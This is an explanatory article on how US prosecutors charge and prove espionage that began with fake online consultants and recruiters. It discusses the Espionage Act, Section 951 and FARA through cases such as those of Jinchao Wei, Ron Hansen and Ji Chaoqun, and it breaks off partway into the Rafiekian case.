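# How US prosecutors charge and prove espionage that began with online consultants and academics

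## How an online approach becomes a criminal case

In online espionage recruitment, a foreign intelligence officer, or someone working for one, poses as a consultant, corporate recruiter or academic and pays people for written reports that eventually contain secrets. Most of the cases that US prosecutors have made public involve China. The writers usually have, or once had, access to government or company secrets. Some of them, and some of the people who found and paid them, end up in federal court.

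Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who spoke fluent Mandarin, is the best-known example. According to ASIS International's *The Cost of a Connection* (2019), a man calling himself Michael Yang contacted Mallory on LinkedIn, claiming to represent a Chinese think tank, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. Mallory took eight classified documents to a meeting in Shanghai with Yang and Yang's supervisor, and US customs officers detained him on his return. A jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to 20 years in 2019. A year later, another judge gave 14 months to Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who had posted fake job advertisements and passed the résumés he received to Chinese intelligence. The two men played different parts in the same kind of operation, and prosecutors charged them under different laws.

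### The usual sequence

*Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a bulletin issued on June 3, 2026 by the domestic security services of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), is the current official description of the method. Recruiters first post openings for foreign-policy or defense analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. They work for a cover company that looks like a legitimate consultancy, think tank or personnel firm and is supposedly based outside China. They rank the résumés by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. Any interview takes place by video, and the recruiter may ask applicants about their government contacts or, if they are serving sailors, about their ship.

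The recruiter next asks for a trial report on a broad subject such as trade or China's relations with another country. If the report is satisfactory, the recruiter says the client needs more privileged information. At some point the recruiter moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app, saying it is more secure. The writer is paid a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report, often through PayPal, Western Union or cryptocurrency from the account of someone the writer has never met.

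Selling an essay drawn from public sources breaks no secrecy law, which is partly why the method works. The recruiter draws an honest analyst into spying gradually, without a single decisive request. The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*, a statement from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS), says that by the time candidates realize something is wrong, they have often already shared information they would otherwise have kept to themselves. This gradual process also makes the crime harder to prosecute, because the prosecutor must show that at some point the target knew what he or she was doing.

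Recruiters used to write directly to people on LinkedIn, but fairly recently they have turned to advertising jobs and increasingly wait for targets to apply, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. A week after the Five Eyes bulletin, the Justice Department seized 13 websites of supposed consultancies that had recruited this way. Advertising saves the recruiter effort, and it may later help a defendant, who can say with some truth that the contact began with a job application.

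Court cases show two further steps, in which the recruiter provides a special device and offers a trip abroad. Both occurred in the case of Jinchao Wei, a sailor on the amphibious assault ship *Essex*, whose contact was an intelligence officer posing as a naval enthusiast employed by a Chinese state shipbuilder. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years for Spying*, the first message came on February 14, 2022. Eight days later, Wei told a Navy friend that the man wanted daily reports of which ships were in dock, and that this was quite obviously espionage. The friend advised him to delete the contact. The next day, Wei moved the conversation to a different encrypted app and began to spy. Over the following 18 months, the officer paid him more than $12,000, gave him a new phone and computer, and offered him and his mother a trip to China.

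Wei was arrested before making any such trip, but Mallory went to China. There is a practical reason to meet there. John Demers, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, said in WABE's *People Are Looking At Your LinkedIn Profile. They Might Be Chinese Spies* that operating inside the United States exposes Chinese officers to the FBI. They can avoid that risk by making first contact online and then meeting in China.

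In their bulletin, the Five Eyes agencies blame China's military intelligence services. Most of the American prosecutions name a different organization, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, which also works through provincial departments. The methods look much alike to the target, but a prosecutor who has to prove which government was behind a false name cannot rely on the bulletin's attribution alone. China's Foreign Ministry told The Record that the allegation was "entirely fabricated".

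### Handler, go-between and target

Three roles recur in these cases. A handler directs a source for an intelligence service, and is either one of its officers or someone working for an officer. A go-between is not an intelligence officer, but finds, approaches or pays sources for one. The target is the person they approach for information, and becomes a defendant only by knowingly supplying it. The handler and go-between normally use cover identities with the target, posing as consultants, recruiters, students or academics.

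Handlers are the hardest to bring to court because they stay abroad, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. Prosecutors can still charge them, sometimes to put the facts on record, but the charge may never lead to a trial. The Justice Department's *Two Arrested and 13 Charged in Three Separate Cases* illustrates the gap between charges and arrests, although those cases concerned other work for the Chinese government, including a scheme to force Chinese nationals to return home. The evidence against a handler therefore tends to come out in someone else's trial. Wei's jurors saw photographs and identification documents, taken from electronic accounts, showing that the man Wei called "Big Brother Andy" was a Chinese intelligence officer.

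A go-between has to deal with both sides and often has to travel, which leaves evidence such as tickets, cash, phones and answers to border officers. Thomas Pauken, an American living in China, pleaded guilty in June 2026 to acting as a Chinese agent. According to the Justice Department's *American Citizen Pleads Guilty to Working as an Agent*, a handler known as "Cathy" paid for several trips to the United States, where Pauken met possible sources and gave them a laptop and a cellphone for writing to Cathy. Pauken received at least $100,000. NOTUS's *American Journalist Pleads Guilty to Acting as a Chinese Government Agent* (2026) reports that border officers had stopped Pauken on arrival with $3,000 in cash about a year and a half before the plea.

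The most recent such case also began at an airport. On September 8, 2026, customs officers in Detroit questioned Di Jin, a Chinese citizen arriving from Shanghai, who said she was going to visit a friend in Washington. The friend, apparently a retired US official, knew nothing of the visit. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese national charged with acting as unregistered foreign agent in US*, Jin told the officers that a contact using a false name had ordered her to delete their messages before she entered the country. She was arrested on September 11. There would probably be no case if she had stayed in Shanghai. The Justice Department's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026) alleges that from about 2022 Jin met current and former officials to collect information for Chinese intelligence, using a Beijing think tank as cover. She has not been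 tried and is presumed innocent.

Targets usually live and work in the United States, so the FBI can arrest them at work or, in Wei's case, on the way to his ship. They also leave the most evidence. Wei had taken thousands of pages from restricted Navy computers, handwritten receipts to get paid, and read a Justice Department press release about another sailor convicted of espionage. But a target may genuinely not know who they are working for. Yeo told the Americans who wrote reports for him that the clients were in Asia, which was true but did not reveal who the clients were.

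Roles can shift during an operation. In October 2026, Liren Lai and Yuance Chen were each sentenced to 30 months for acting as Chinese agents. According to the Justice Department's *Two Men Sentenced for Acting as Agents of the People’s Republic* (2026), Lai recruited Chen and was at first the intermediary between him and the MSS officers, who later gave Chen assignments directly. While in China, the two men had also arranged for people in California to leave a backpack with about $10,000 in a locker at a recreation center. This method of payment, in which the payer and recipient never meet, is called a "dead drop".

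### From investigation to appeal

A federal case starts with an investigation, which in espionage cases is usually run by the FBI and may stay secret for years. Agents who need to make an arrest quickly can file a sworn complaint, a statement of facts that a magistrate judge must find sufficient. To take a serious charge to trial, prosecutors normally need a grand jury of citizens to hear their evidence and vote for an indictment. The defendant then pleads guilty or stands trial. After a guilty verdict, the defense can file post-verdict motions for a new trial or for a judgment of acquittal, a ruling that no reasonable jury could convict on the evidence. If the conviction stands, the judge decides the sentence after considering the federal sentencing guidelines and other factors set by Congress. The defendant can then appeal.

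Court rulings after a conviction can change the outcome. A jury convicted Bijan Rafiekian, whose case did not involve an online approach, of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, but the trial judge threw out the verdict. The appeals court reversed the acquittal, the judge ordered a new trial, and in 2023 the appeals court upheld that order, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *US v. Bijan Rafiekian* (2023). Mallory complained on appeal that the judge had let the jury see sensitive exhibits while withholding them from the public, according to Justia's *US v. Kevin Mallory* (2022). The appeals court affirmed his convictions.

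An element is a fact that the prosecution must prove to establish a particular crime. If it fails to prove any one of them, that charge fails, however damaging the other evidence is. The prosecution must prove each element beyond a reasonable doubt, the most demanding standard in American law, which requires jurors to be firmly convinced but not to exclude every imaginable doubt. Jurors apply this standard to each charge separately. A jury convicted Wei on six counts and acquitted him on a seventh, which alleged fraud in obtaining citizenship. The statutory maximum is the longest sentence that the law permits for an offense, and it is a poor predictor of the actual sentence. Wei faced life in prison on each of two espionage counts and received 200 months. Yeo faced up to ten years for acting as an unregistered agent and received 14 months.

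### What the public record leaves out

Court files contain only the approaches that worked, that investigators detected and that prosecutors thought they could prove, which leaves out a great many others. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, said in 2023 that suspected Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in the UK online, which DIGIT reported was double the previous figure. That total counts everyone contacted, whether or not they were recruited. Demers did not know how many Americans an officer must approach to persuade one, but called the number "significantly high". He added that some investigations had not led to charges, and that there were spies the government did not know about.

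A few of the failed approaches are public because the targets talked. Yeo contacted Stephen Preston, a retired Army counterintelligence officer, in late 2018; ClearanceJobs reports that Preston later wrote about the encounter on LinkedIn to warn others. Reporters at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) were also approached after publishing an investigation of China. ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* describes a "William Harrison" of a Singapore firm who offered $300 an article and then moved to WhatsApp, where his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name. Other cases end with a lost job or a revoked security clearance, which the Five Eyes agencies list beside criminal prosecution among the outcomes they have seen.

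Even a successful prosecution can leave most of an operation unknown. Yeo's fake consultancy drew more than 400 résumés, about 90 percent of them from military and government personnel with clearances. Dawn gives only the jobs of some of the people he later paid: a civilian on the F-35B fighter program, an Army officer at the Pentagon, and a State Department official. The known cases are therefore good evidence of how prosecutors build a charge, but they don't reliably show how often online recruitment succeeds. The strength of the evidence also varies from case to case. An indictment contains only allegations, a guilty plea rests on facts the defendant has admitted, and a trial verdict rests on evidence the defense had the chance to challenge.

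### Three charges and one question

Prosecutors can bring three main charges. The Espionage Act, chiefly Sections 793 and 794 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime to gather or pass national defense information. This is closely held information about US defense that could harm the country or help a foreign one if disclosed. The unregistered-agent law, Section 951, makes it a crime to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the Attorney General. The economic espionage law, Section 1831, makes it a crime to steal a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body or agent acting for one.

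These charges differ in how they connect the defendant to a foreign state. The prosecutor may have to prove who received the information, who directed the defendant, or whom the theft would benefit. Suppose that an engineer sends a confidential design to a "consultant" whose account then becomes inactive. Messages on the engineer's phone might prove an intention to help the Chinese government, while nothing proves that any official asked for the design. A charge of economic espionage could then succeed, but an unregistered-agent charge would fail. If the design were a closely held plan for a Navy ship, the Espionage Act would also be relevant.

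## Charging under the Espionage Act

Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917, when the United States entered the First World War. It still carries the heaviest penalties of the three main charges. Two of its sections apply to people who supply secrets to a false consultant. Section 793 covers gathering national defense information, passing it to someone not entitled to receive it, or mishandling it. Section 794 covers delivering it to a foreign country or its people, which a federal appeals court called "classic spying", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017).

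### What prosecutors must prove

Section 793 of the U.S. Code, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, contains several offenses with different rules about the defendant's state of mind. Section 794(a), the main offense in *Gathering or delivering defense information to aid foreign government*, covers a narrower set of recipients and carries a much higher maximum penalty.

| Provision | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum |
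|---|---|---|---|
| 793(a)–(c) | Gathering, copying or receiving defense information | Intent or reason to believe that it is to be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
| 793(d)–(e) | Passing it to anyone not entitled to receive it, or keeping it | Willfulness; for information other than documents and objects, also reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
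| 793(f) | Letting it go astray, or failing to report a known loss | Gross negligence, or knowledge of the loss | 10 years |
| 794(a) | Delivering it to a foreign government, or to its agents, subjects or citizens | Intent or reason to believe that it is to be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in limited cases |

Neither section defines national defense information. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read the phrase broadly to cover the armed forces and "the related activities of national preparedness". Prosecutors must also prove that the information was secret and that its disclosure could harm the United States or benefit a foreign country. The jury decides whether a particular document qualifies. An unmarked document can qualify, but a classification marking helps the prosecution a good deal because judges tend to defer to officials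 about what needs protecting.

The words "intent or reason to believe" make the defendant's state of mind easier to prove than it may sound. Prosecutors need to show only that the defendant had reason to believe the information would serve either of the two purposes, even if he or she didn't want to hurt anyone. A sailor who loves the United States but sells ship plans to China for spending money has committed the offense if he had reason to believe that China would benefit. The Supreme Court preserved some protection for the innocent in *Gorin* by reading the phrase as requiring bad faith. Prosecutors sometimes list willfulness as a further element, which generally means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

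Section 793(d) and (e) require more proof for information passed from memory than for documents, which can matter for people who write reports. If a target sends a consultant a defense document, prosecutors need to prove only that he did so willfully. But if he writes down what he remembers from a briefing, they must also prove that he had reason to believe the information could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. This is easier to prove when the writer has held a clearance. The Congressional Research Service cites a judge who held that jurors could largely infer this belief from the fact that the information was classified. Judges have disagreed about how much more the provision requires. In a 2006 case against two lobbyists, one judge required proof of a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or aid a foreign government, but later judges declined to follow that reading.

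Section 794 covers more recipients than foreign governments recognized by the United States. It also includes unrecognized governments, parties and armed forces within a foreign country, and any "representative, officer, agent, employee, subject, or citizen" of these. Delivery can be indirect, so using a go-between is no defense. The Congressional Research Service summarizes the recipients as agents of foreign governments, but on the statute's plain wording an ordinary Chinese citizen would qualify. The Justice Department's *Synopses Of Key National Defense And National Security Provisions* also describes the recipients as "agents or subjects of foreign countries".

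Unlike an unregistered-agent charge, a charge under Section 794 does not require proof that a foreign government directed or controlled the defendant. A clerk who mails a war plan to an embassy unasked commits the same offense as a source who has taken orders for years. Prosecutors still usually try to prove that the defendant's contact was an intelligence officer, because a defendant who knew or suspected this had an obvious reason to believe that the information would help a foreign state.

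Section 794(a) covers attempts to deliver information as well as completed deliveries, and both carry the same maximum sentence. Conspiracy carries that maximum too, and requires an agreement between at least two people and some act by one of them to carry it out. Section 793 has a matching conspiracy provision with a ten-year maximum sentence. The death penalty is available under Section 794(a) only if the jury finds that the offense led a foreign power to identify a US agent who died as a result, or that it directly concerned nuclear weapons, war plans or certain other major defense secrets.

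### The evidence against Jinchao Wei

Prosecutors rarely use Section 794. Before Wei's arrest in August 2023, they had charged it only five times in six years nationwide, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Navy Sailor Arrested and Charged with Espionage* (2023). Wei, a machinist's mate with a security clearance, eventually faced seven counts: one of conspiracy to commit espionage, one of espionage, four of exporting military technical data without a license or conspiring to do so, and one of naturalization fraud.

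Delivery was the easiest element to prove. The jury saw or heard the phone conversations, electronic messages and audio messages that Wei had exchanged with his handler. Investigators had monitored his phone and bugged his apartment, according to the Miami Herald's *‘I’m screwed.’ Navy sailor caught spying for China while stationed in CA*. In *Order Denying Defendant's (1) Motion for Disclosure of FISA Related Materials*, trial judge Marilyn Huff refused to give the defense information about the surveillance, which fell under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), or to exclude the evidence it had produced. Wei also admitted after his arrest that he had sold the material to his handler.

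According to the indictment, Wei sent about 30 technical manuals in June 2022 and received $5,000. He sent 26 more in August, then a weapons-control manual in October. The Justice Department puts the total at about 60 manuals, plus dozens of photographs and papers. Wei also gave the locations of Navy ships, described the *Essex*'s defensive weapons and reported mechanical problems on his own and other ships.

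Prosecutors had the photographs and identity documents from the handler's electronic accounts to prove who received all this. Wei's lawyer, Sean Jones, told reporters after the verdict that the handler's "exact affiliation with the Chinese government remains unclear". At trial, Jones had argued that Wei thought the handler was a Chinese academic interested in military ships, according to the Times of San Diego (2025). Neither point does much to rebut this element, because Section 794 covers delivery to a foreign country's citizens, and a Chinese academic is normally a Chinese citizen. Jones's argument at trial was useful to the defense mainly as a claim about what Wei knew.

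The status of the manuals was less clear. The Miami Herald called the documents classified, but in his interview with agents Wei spoke of sharing "the unclassified document". Jones compared many of them to a car owner's manual and told the jury that much of the material was already online. Adam Barry, a prosecutor, denied that it was online. After the trial, Jones described what Wei had sold as "outdated maintenance manuals to a broken and obsolete steam powered ship".

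Unclassified manuals could still be national defense information if they met the ordinary tests of potential damage and secrecy. The manuals Wei took explained the power, steering, weapons control and aircraft elevators of the *Essex* and similar ships, and how crews dealt with damage. Barry argued that an enemy could use the information to target or sabotage ships, which is relevant to potential damage even if the *Essex* was in poor repair. On secrecy, Wei had taken the material from restricted Navy computer systems, and many of the manuals had conspicuous export-control warnings on their covers. The indictment alleged that the August batch also carried a notice that the Navy considered the contents "critical technology".

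Export controls limit which technical data may go abroad, and they also apply to products that private companies develop and sell, so an export warning does not by itself make a manual defense information. But on a Navy manual from a restricted system, the warning was good evidence that the government limited who could have the manual, and it made it harder for Wei to claim he thought anyone was free to read it. The handler's conduct supported the same conclusions. According to the indictment, he told Wei to gather military information that was not public, and confirmed that at least ten of the first 30 manuals were useful to him.

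Jurors do not give reasons, so it is unclear whether they relied on the manuals, the ship locations or something else. Prosecutors also brought export counts, which required proof that Wei had knowingly sent controlled technical data abroad without a license, but not that the data was national defense information or that a foreign government had received it. Each export count carried up to 20 years, so Wei could have faced a long sentence even if the jury had acquitted him on the espionage counts.

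Most of the argument about Wei's state of mind concerned his early remark to a Navy friend about espionage. Jones said that the remark referred to a single request, which Wei refused, and that the contact then reassured him that later requests were harmless. That could explain the remark, but it hardly explains Wei's conduct over the next 18 months. He used digital dead drops that disappeared after 72 hours, and deleted messages and accounts. The Navy had recently trained him on how foreign governments recruit sources, and prosecutors also pointed to his search for news of an earlier spy case. According to the superseding indictment, about a year into the arrangement he boasted to a relative that other sailors drove cabs for extra money while "all he had to do was leak secrets". When agents asked him to describe what he had been doing, he answered "espionage".

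Both sides agreed that Wei had no political or ideological motive. Jones, for the defense, argued that this showed Wei had never intended to commit espionage, while Barry, for the prosecution, told the jury that "Jinchao Wei's allegiance was to Jinchao Wei". Barry had the stronger legal argument because a defendant who sells information for money can still have reason to believe that it will benefit the buyer's country.

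After a five-day trial and a day of deliberation, the jury convicted Wei on August 20, 2025 of everything except naturalization fraud. His lawyers repeated their arguments about the value of the manuals at his sentencing in January 2026, where those arguments had a better chance. As Courthouse News' *US Navy sailor sentenced for spying for China* recounts, they pointed out that the government had watched him for a year instead of stopping him, and asked for 30 months. That was close to the sentence given to Wenheng Zhao, a sailor who had dealt with the same officer but pleaded guilty to conspiracy and bribery. Prosecutors asked for 22 years. Huff imposed 200 months, which was much closer to the prosecutors' request.

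### Charging an attempt or an agreement

The FBI usually prefers to arrest a source before the secrets leave the country. Prosecutors then have to base the charge on what the defendant attempted or agreed to do.

Ron Hansen, a former officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, faced the first kind of charge. The Justice Department's *Statement by Defendant in Advance of Plea of Guilty and Plea Agreement* (2019) contains his own account of the facts. Chinese intelligence agents began recruiting him in early 2014, and he met them regularly in China. From 2016 he asked a serving DIA officer for defense information and offered to sell it to the Chinese on the officer's behalf. He explained how to record classified material without detection and how to launder the money. The officer reported him and became an FBI source.

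On June 2, 2018, the officer gave Hansen documents about US military readiness in a particular region. They were marked SECRET and NOFORN, which bars release to foreign nationals. Hansen read them, asked questions and took notes, some of which he planned to conceal in the text of an electronic document before his flight to China. FBI agents arrested him that day as he was leaving, so none of this material reached his handlers.

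Hansen pleaded guilty to the first count of his indictment, an attempt to deliver defense information under Section 794(a). The plea agreement lists only two elements: that he tried to communicate national defense information to an agent of a foreign government, and that he did so with intent or reason to believe that it would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. He admitted that the US government held the information closely and that he meant to give it to the Chinese agents he had been meeting. Because the information had classification markings, prosecutors avoided most of the argument they later had to make about Wei's manuals.

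Hansen had also received hundreds of thousands of dollars from the Chinese for earlier information, some of it gathered at industry conferences. The offense he admitted rested on the SECRET documents instead. Prosecutors would have had much more trouble showing that the government closely held information that speakers had shared at a conference. The Justice Department's *Felony Complaint* had also accused Hansen of acting as an unregistered agent, smuggling cash and structuring transactions (splitting them up to avoid bank reporting rules). Under the plea agreement, prosecutors dropped the other 14 counts of the indictment, and the two sides agreed on a sentence of 15 years, but the judge gave him ten.

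Glenn Shriver had even less to deliver. In 2004, as a recent graduate living in Shanghai, he answered an English-language advertisement for people with a background in East Asian studies to write a political paper. His paper was about US-Chinese relations over North Korea and Taiwan. A woman calling herself "Amanda" paid him $120 for it and later introduced him to a "Mr. Wu" and a "Mr. Tang", according to court papers quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Mr. Wu and Mr. Tang*. Recruiters now make much the same approach through online job sites.

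The two men were intelligence officers, and Shriver agreed to look for a government job that would give him secrets to sell. He applied to the State Department and the CIA, and the officers paid him more than $70,000 over three meetings, including $40,000 for the CIA application. The CIA's background screening then stopped him. Prosecutors said he had never gained access to classified information, Courthouse News reported.

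An attempt charge would have been awkward because Shriver had no defense information and no job that gave him access to any. Conspiracy fitted better because he had made an agreement and applied to the CIA to carry it out. In October 2010 he pleaded guilty to a one-count criminal information, a charge that prosecutors file without a grand jury when the defendant agrees. According to the Justice Department's *Michigan Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Spy for the People’s Republic*, the count was conspiracy to communicate national defense information "to a person not entitled to receive it".

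Those words come from Section 793, so the maximum was ten years. Shriver admitted that he had meant to pass secrets to Chinese intelligence officers. That would seem to fit conspiracy under Section 794 as well, which carries a possible life sentence. The lesser charge was presumably part of the plea bargain. Both sides recommended 48 months, and the judge imposed that term.

Section 793 is also useful when a source's knowledge of the buyer is uncertain, because it covers disclosure to anyone not entitled to receive defense information, whether or not that person works for a government. Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, pleaded guilty in August 2024 to conspiring to disclose defense information to a contact in Hong Kong whose official connections he only suspected, according to Ward (2024), in *US Army intelligence analyst pleads guilty to selling military secrets to China*.

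### Information outside the Espionage Act

The Espionage Act covers a company's secrets only if they relate to national defense. The design of an unreleased consumer product does not qualify, however valuable it is and even if the buyer is a Chinese intelligence officer. Privately owned information can still qualify, since Section 793(a) expressly includes places where military equipment is "the subject of research or development" under a government contract. An engineer's drawings for a Navy radar could therefore be covered, but prosecutors would have to use the trade-secret laws if the drawings were for a commercial product.

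Even some classified information may not qualify as national defense information. Officials can classify material to protect foreign relations, and a negotiating position on tariffs may be secret but have little to do with military preparedness. In some of these cases, prosecutors can use 50 U.S.C. 783, which makes it a crime for government employees to give classified information to someone they have reason to believe represents a foreign government. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. But the law covers only current employees, and recruiters are also interested in former ones.

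The most important gap concerns public information, because a false consultant usually requests it first. Before the United States entered the Second World War, Edmund Heine sent reports on the American aircraft industry to contacts in Germany. He had compiled them from magazines, technical catalogues, correspondence with manufacturers and conversations at the New York World's Fair. A jury convicted him of conspiring to violate the Espionage Act, but a federal appeals court reversed that conviction in 1945. The reports may well have been useful to Germany, but Heine had drawn them from sources open to anyone willing to look, and the armed services had not tried to keep the information secret.

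This defense has limits. In *United States v. Squillacote* (2000), another appeals court held that official information does not necessarily become public when unofficial sources publish something similar. A government document can confirm which published account is right, and a foreign service may be willing to pay for that. An analyst who uses a sentence from a restricted report to show which newspaper article is correct can no longer rely on Heine's case. The appeals court in Heine's own case left in place his separate conviction for failing to register as a foreign agent.

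## Charging as an unregistered agent

Heine's case shows that even when the information was public, prosecutors can still charge a defendant with secretly working for a foreign government. When an intelligence service is involved, they usually do this under Section 951, the unregistered-agent law. According to *FARA vs. 18 U.S.C. § 951* (Jeffress, 2022), the law has a reputation as "espionage lite". That fits the penalty, which is at most ten years in prison, compared with life under Section 794. Prosecutors need not show that any secret changed hands, but they must connect the defendant to a foreign official, so the case is not always easier to prove.

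### What the law covers

The official text in govinfo's *Agents of foreign governments* defines an agent as someone who agrees to work in the United States under the "direction or control" of a foreign government or official. Prosecutors therefore have to prove that the defendant made such an agreement with a foreign government or official, and acted inside the United States without first notifying the Attorney General. The lack of notice is rarely in dispute when someone has worked secretly for an intelligence service.

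Under Section 951, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew he or she was acting for a foreign government. In *United States v. Campa* (2008), a federal appeals court held that they need not also prove the defendant knew about the duty to give notice, so a jury can convict a go-between who has never heard of the statute.

A person can be convicted of acting as an unregistered foreign agent even if the conduct would otherwise be legal. Judge St. Eve recounts in *United States v. Ji Chaoqun* (2024) that Congress passed the original version of the statute in 1917 out of concern that Germany was influencing the American decision on entering the First World War, partly through activity that broke no criminal law. In a 2005 case, Dumeisi argued that he had only gathered publicly available information, published news articles and talked to consular officials. The appeals court upheld his conviction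 because there was evidence that he had knowingly done these things for Iraq's intelligence service.

Section 951 applies at an earlier stage of recruitment than the Espionage Act. Suppose a retired official in Virginia writes a paper on tariffs, using only newspapers, for a client she knows to be a Chinese intelligence officer. The paper contains no defense information, so Sections 793 and 794 do not apply. But if she has agreed to take the officer's assignments and has notified nobody, she has probably violated Section 951. Such cases are difficult for prosecutors because the handler's cover is usually intact at this stage, and a recruit may honestly think she is writing for a consultancy.

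Three of the law's four exceptions cover diplomats, publicly acknowledged representatives of foreign governments, and their staff. The fourth covers "any person engaged in a legal commercial transaction". Justice Department regulations, quoted by Judge Wynn (2021) in *United States v. Bijan Rafiekian*, define these transactions as any exchange, purchase or sale that no federal or state law prohibits, expressly including sales of information. Taken alone, that wording seems to protect a consultant who sells a lawful report to a foreign ministry.

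This exception does not cover agents of Cuba or of any other country that the President reports to Congress as a threat to national security. Until 1993 the statute also listed the Soviet Union and much of Eastern Europe. It does not name China. In St. Eve's example, a lawyer who represents the legitimate interests of a Chinese state-owned company need not give notice, but a lawyer for Cuban interests must.

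### The Foreign Agents Registration Act

People often confuse Section 951 with the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA). FARA is a disclosure law meant to let the public know when a foreign interest is behind an attempt to influence American opinion or policy. The comparison below draws on Jeffress and on the Justice Department's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| | Section 951 | FARA |
|---|---|---|
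| Conduct | Any act in the United States | Political activity, publicity work, political consulting, raising or paying out money, and representing a foreign interest to US officials |
| Foreign side | A government or official | Also political parties, companies and private individuals |
| Relationship | Agreement to operate under direction or control | Also acting at the foreign party's request |
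| State of mind | Knowledge of acting for a foreign government | Willfulness |
| Maximum | 10 years | 5 years |

Someone who poses as a consultant to buy private reports from a former official is collecting information rather than trying to influence the public, so FARA is usually the wrong law. FARA and Section 951 overlap when an agent does both, and registering under FARA is one way to give the notice that Section 951 requires. Defendants have some reason to prefer the milder FARA label. After Thomas Pauken pleaded guilty under Section 951, his father insisted to NOTUS that the crime was a failure to register under FARA.

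### Ji Chaoqun's appeal

Ji Chaoqun came to Chicago from China in 2013 to study electrical engineering. An MSS officer had approached him at a career fair that January, and another had paid for his flight. On a visit home that winter, he met several officers, including Yanjun Xu, who specialized in stealing aviation secrets. Photographs on Ji's phone showed stacks of $100 bills and a training manual on how to answer the FBI's questions. Another showed an MSS registration form for personnel working overseas, with his name already filled in.

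Ji's work in return was modest. In August 2015 Xu asked him to buy background reports on eight scientists, most of them born in China or Taiwan, who worked on aviation technology in the United States. Ji legally bought the reports from companies Xu had named and sent them in an encrypted file under the subject line "Midterm test questions". He later did the same for a ninth person, and Xu paid him $1,000.

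Ji also offered a school friend a share of $20,000 to befriend aircraft engineers, though he does not seem to have pursued the plan. In 2016 he enlisted in the Army Reserves through a program that would speed up his citizenship application. After Xu's arrest in Belgium in 2018, an FBI agent posing as an MSS officer met Ji three times and recorded him in a hotel room. Ji said that once he was a citizen he would look for jobs with top-secret clearance, including at the CIA, the FBI and NASA. In 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered agent, among other offenses, and the judge sentenced him to 96 months in prison.

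On appeal, Ji argued that the jurors should have had to agree on which act made him guilty, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, disagreed. Jurors must agree on every element of an offense, but not on the means by which the defendant committed it. If an offense requires a deadly weapon, for example, a jury can convict even if some jurors think the defendant used a knife and others think he used a bat. St. Eve reasoned that the act in Section 951 is only a means, because the statute does not specify any kind of act, and neither the crime nor the maximum penalty depends on which act the defendant committed. One juror could therefore rely on Ji's offer to his friend and another on his enlistment.

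The enlistment is an awkward example because St. Eve describes the law as covering acts done at a foreign government's direction or control, yet by her own account the MSS had not told Ji to enlist. The best explanation is presumably that Ji had already agreed to serve the MSS for the long term and enlisted as part of that service, so he was still acting as its agent even though enlisting was his own idea. But a defendant with a looser arrangement with a foreign government could fairly argue that he was not acting as an agent when he took a step he chose himself.

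The government also showed the jury acts that the indictment did not mention, including Ji's messages to his friend and an unfinished application to an FBI internship program. The court allowed this because the indictment accused him in general terms of acting as a foreign agent. Under the ruling, prosecutors can describe a long series of small favors without persuading all 12 jurors that any particular one was criminal.

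Ji's other main argument was that buying background reports fell under the commercial exception because it was a legal commercial transaction, and that prosecutors should have had to prove otherwise. The court held that the exception protects people whose whole relationship with the foreign government is commercial, and that a lawful purchase does not qualify if it is made for espionage. Otherwise, a foreign agent could escape the law by sticking to legal acts.

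The court also held that the defendant must raise the exception and prove that it applies. It relied on an old rule that prosecutors need not disprove an exception Congress put in a separate clause. St. Eve added that the defendant is more likely to have the documents that would show an honest business relationship. Ji was not allowed to present this defense to the jury. The trial judge was entitled to exclude it because Ji had offered no argument that his dealings with the MSS were strictly commercial.

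Someone recruited by a false consultancy would have more paperwork than Ji, such as a job advertisement, a contract or invoices. These could be valuable evidence that the recruit thought the client was genuine, and the prosecution has to prove that he did not. They would help less with the commercial exception. As St. Eve explains, a person who qualifies for the exception is acting as a foreign government's agent, but is excused because of the nature of the relationship. A defendant needs the exception only if the jury is otherwise satisfied that he knowingly worked under foreign direction, and by then it will be hard to persuade jurors that the relationship was ordinary business.

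Ji's lawyers had also tried to keep the hotel recordings from the jury, arguing that no Chinese person could reasonably refuse to talk to an MSS officer. The court replied that a statement is involuntary only if American officials coerce it, and that Ji had seemed composed and eager to talk, and had sometimes laughed. He had never claimed that the MSS forced him to commit the offense, so the court did not have to decide whether such pressure could excuse an agent. It affirmed his conviction and sentence on July 10, 2024.

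### Direction or control

Prosecutors could name the officers who recruited and paid Ji. In cases with less evidence, the parties argue about what "direction or control" means. The fullest discussion comes from the Fourth Circuit, which hears appeals from the Virginia court where Pauken pleaded guilty.

Bijan Rafiekian founded a consulting firm with Michael Flynn, a retired general. In 2016 the firm took on a project to discredit Fethullah Gulen, a preacher living in Pennsylvania whom Turkey blamed for an attempted coup and wanted extradited. The nominal client was a Dutch company owned by a Turkish businessman, Ekim Alptekin, but prosecutors alleged that the real client was the Turkish government.

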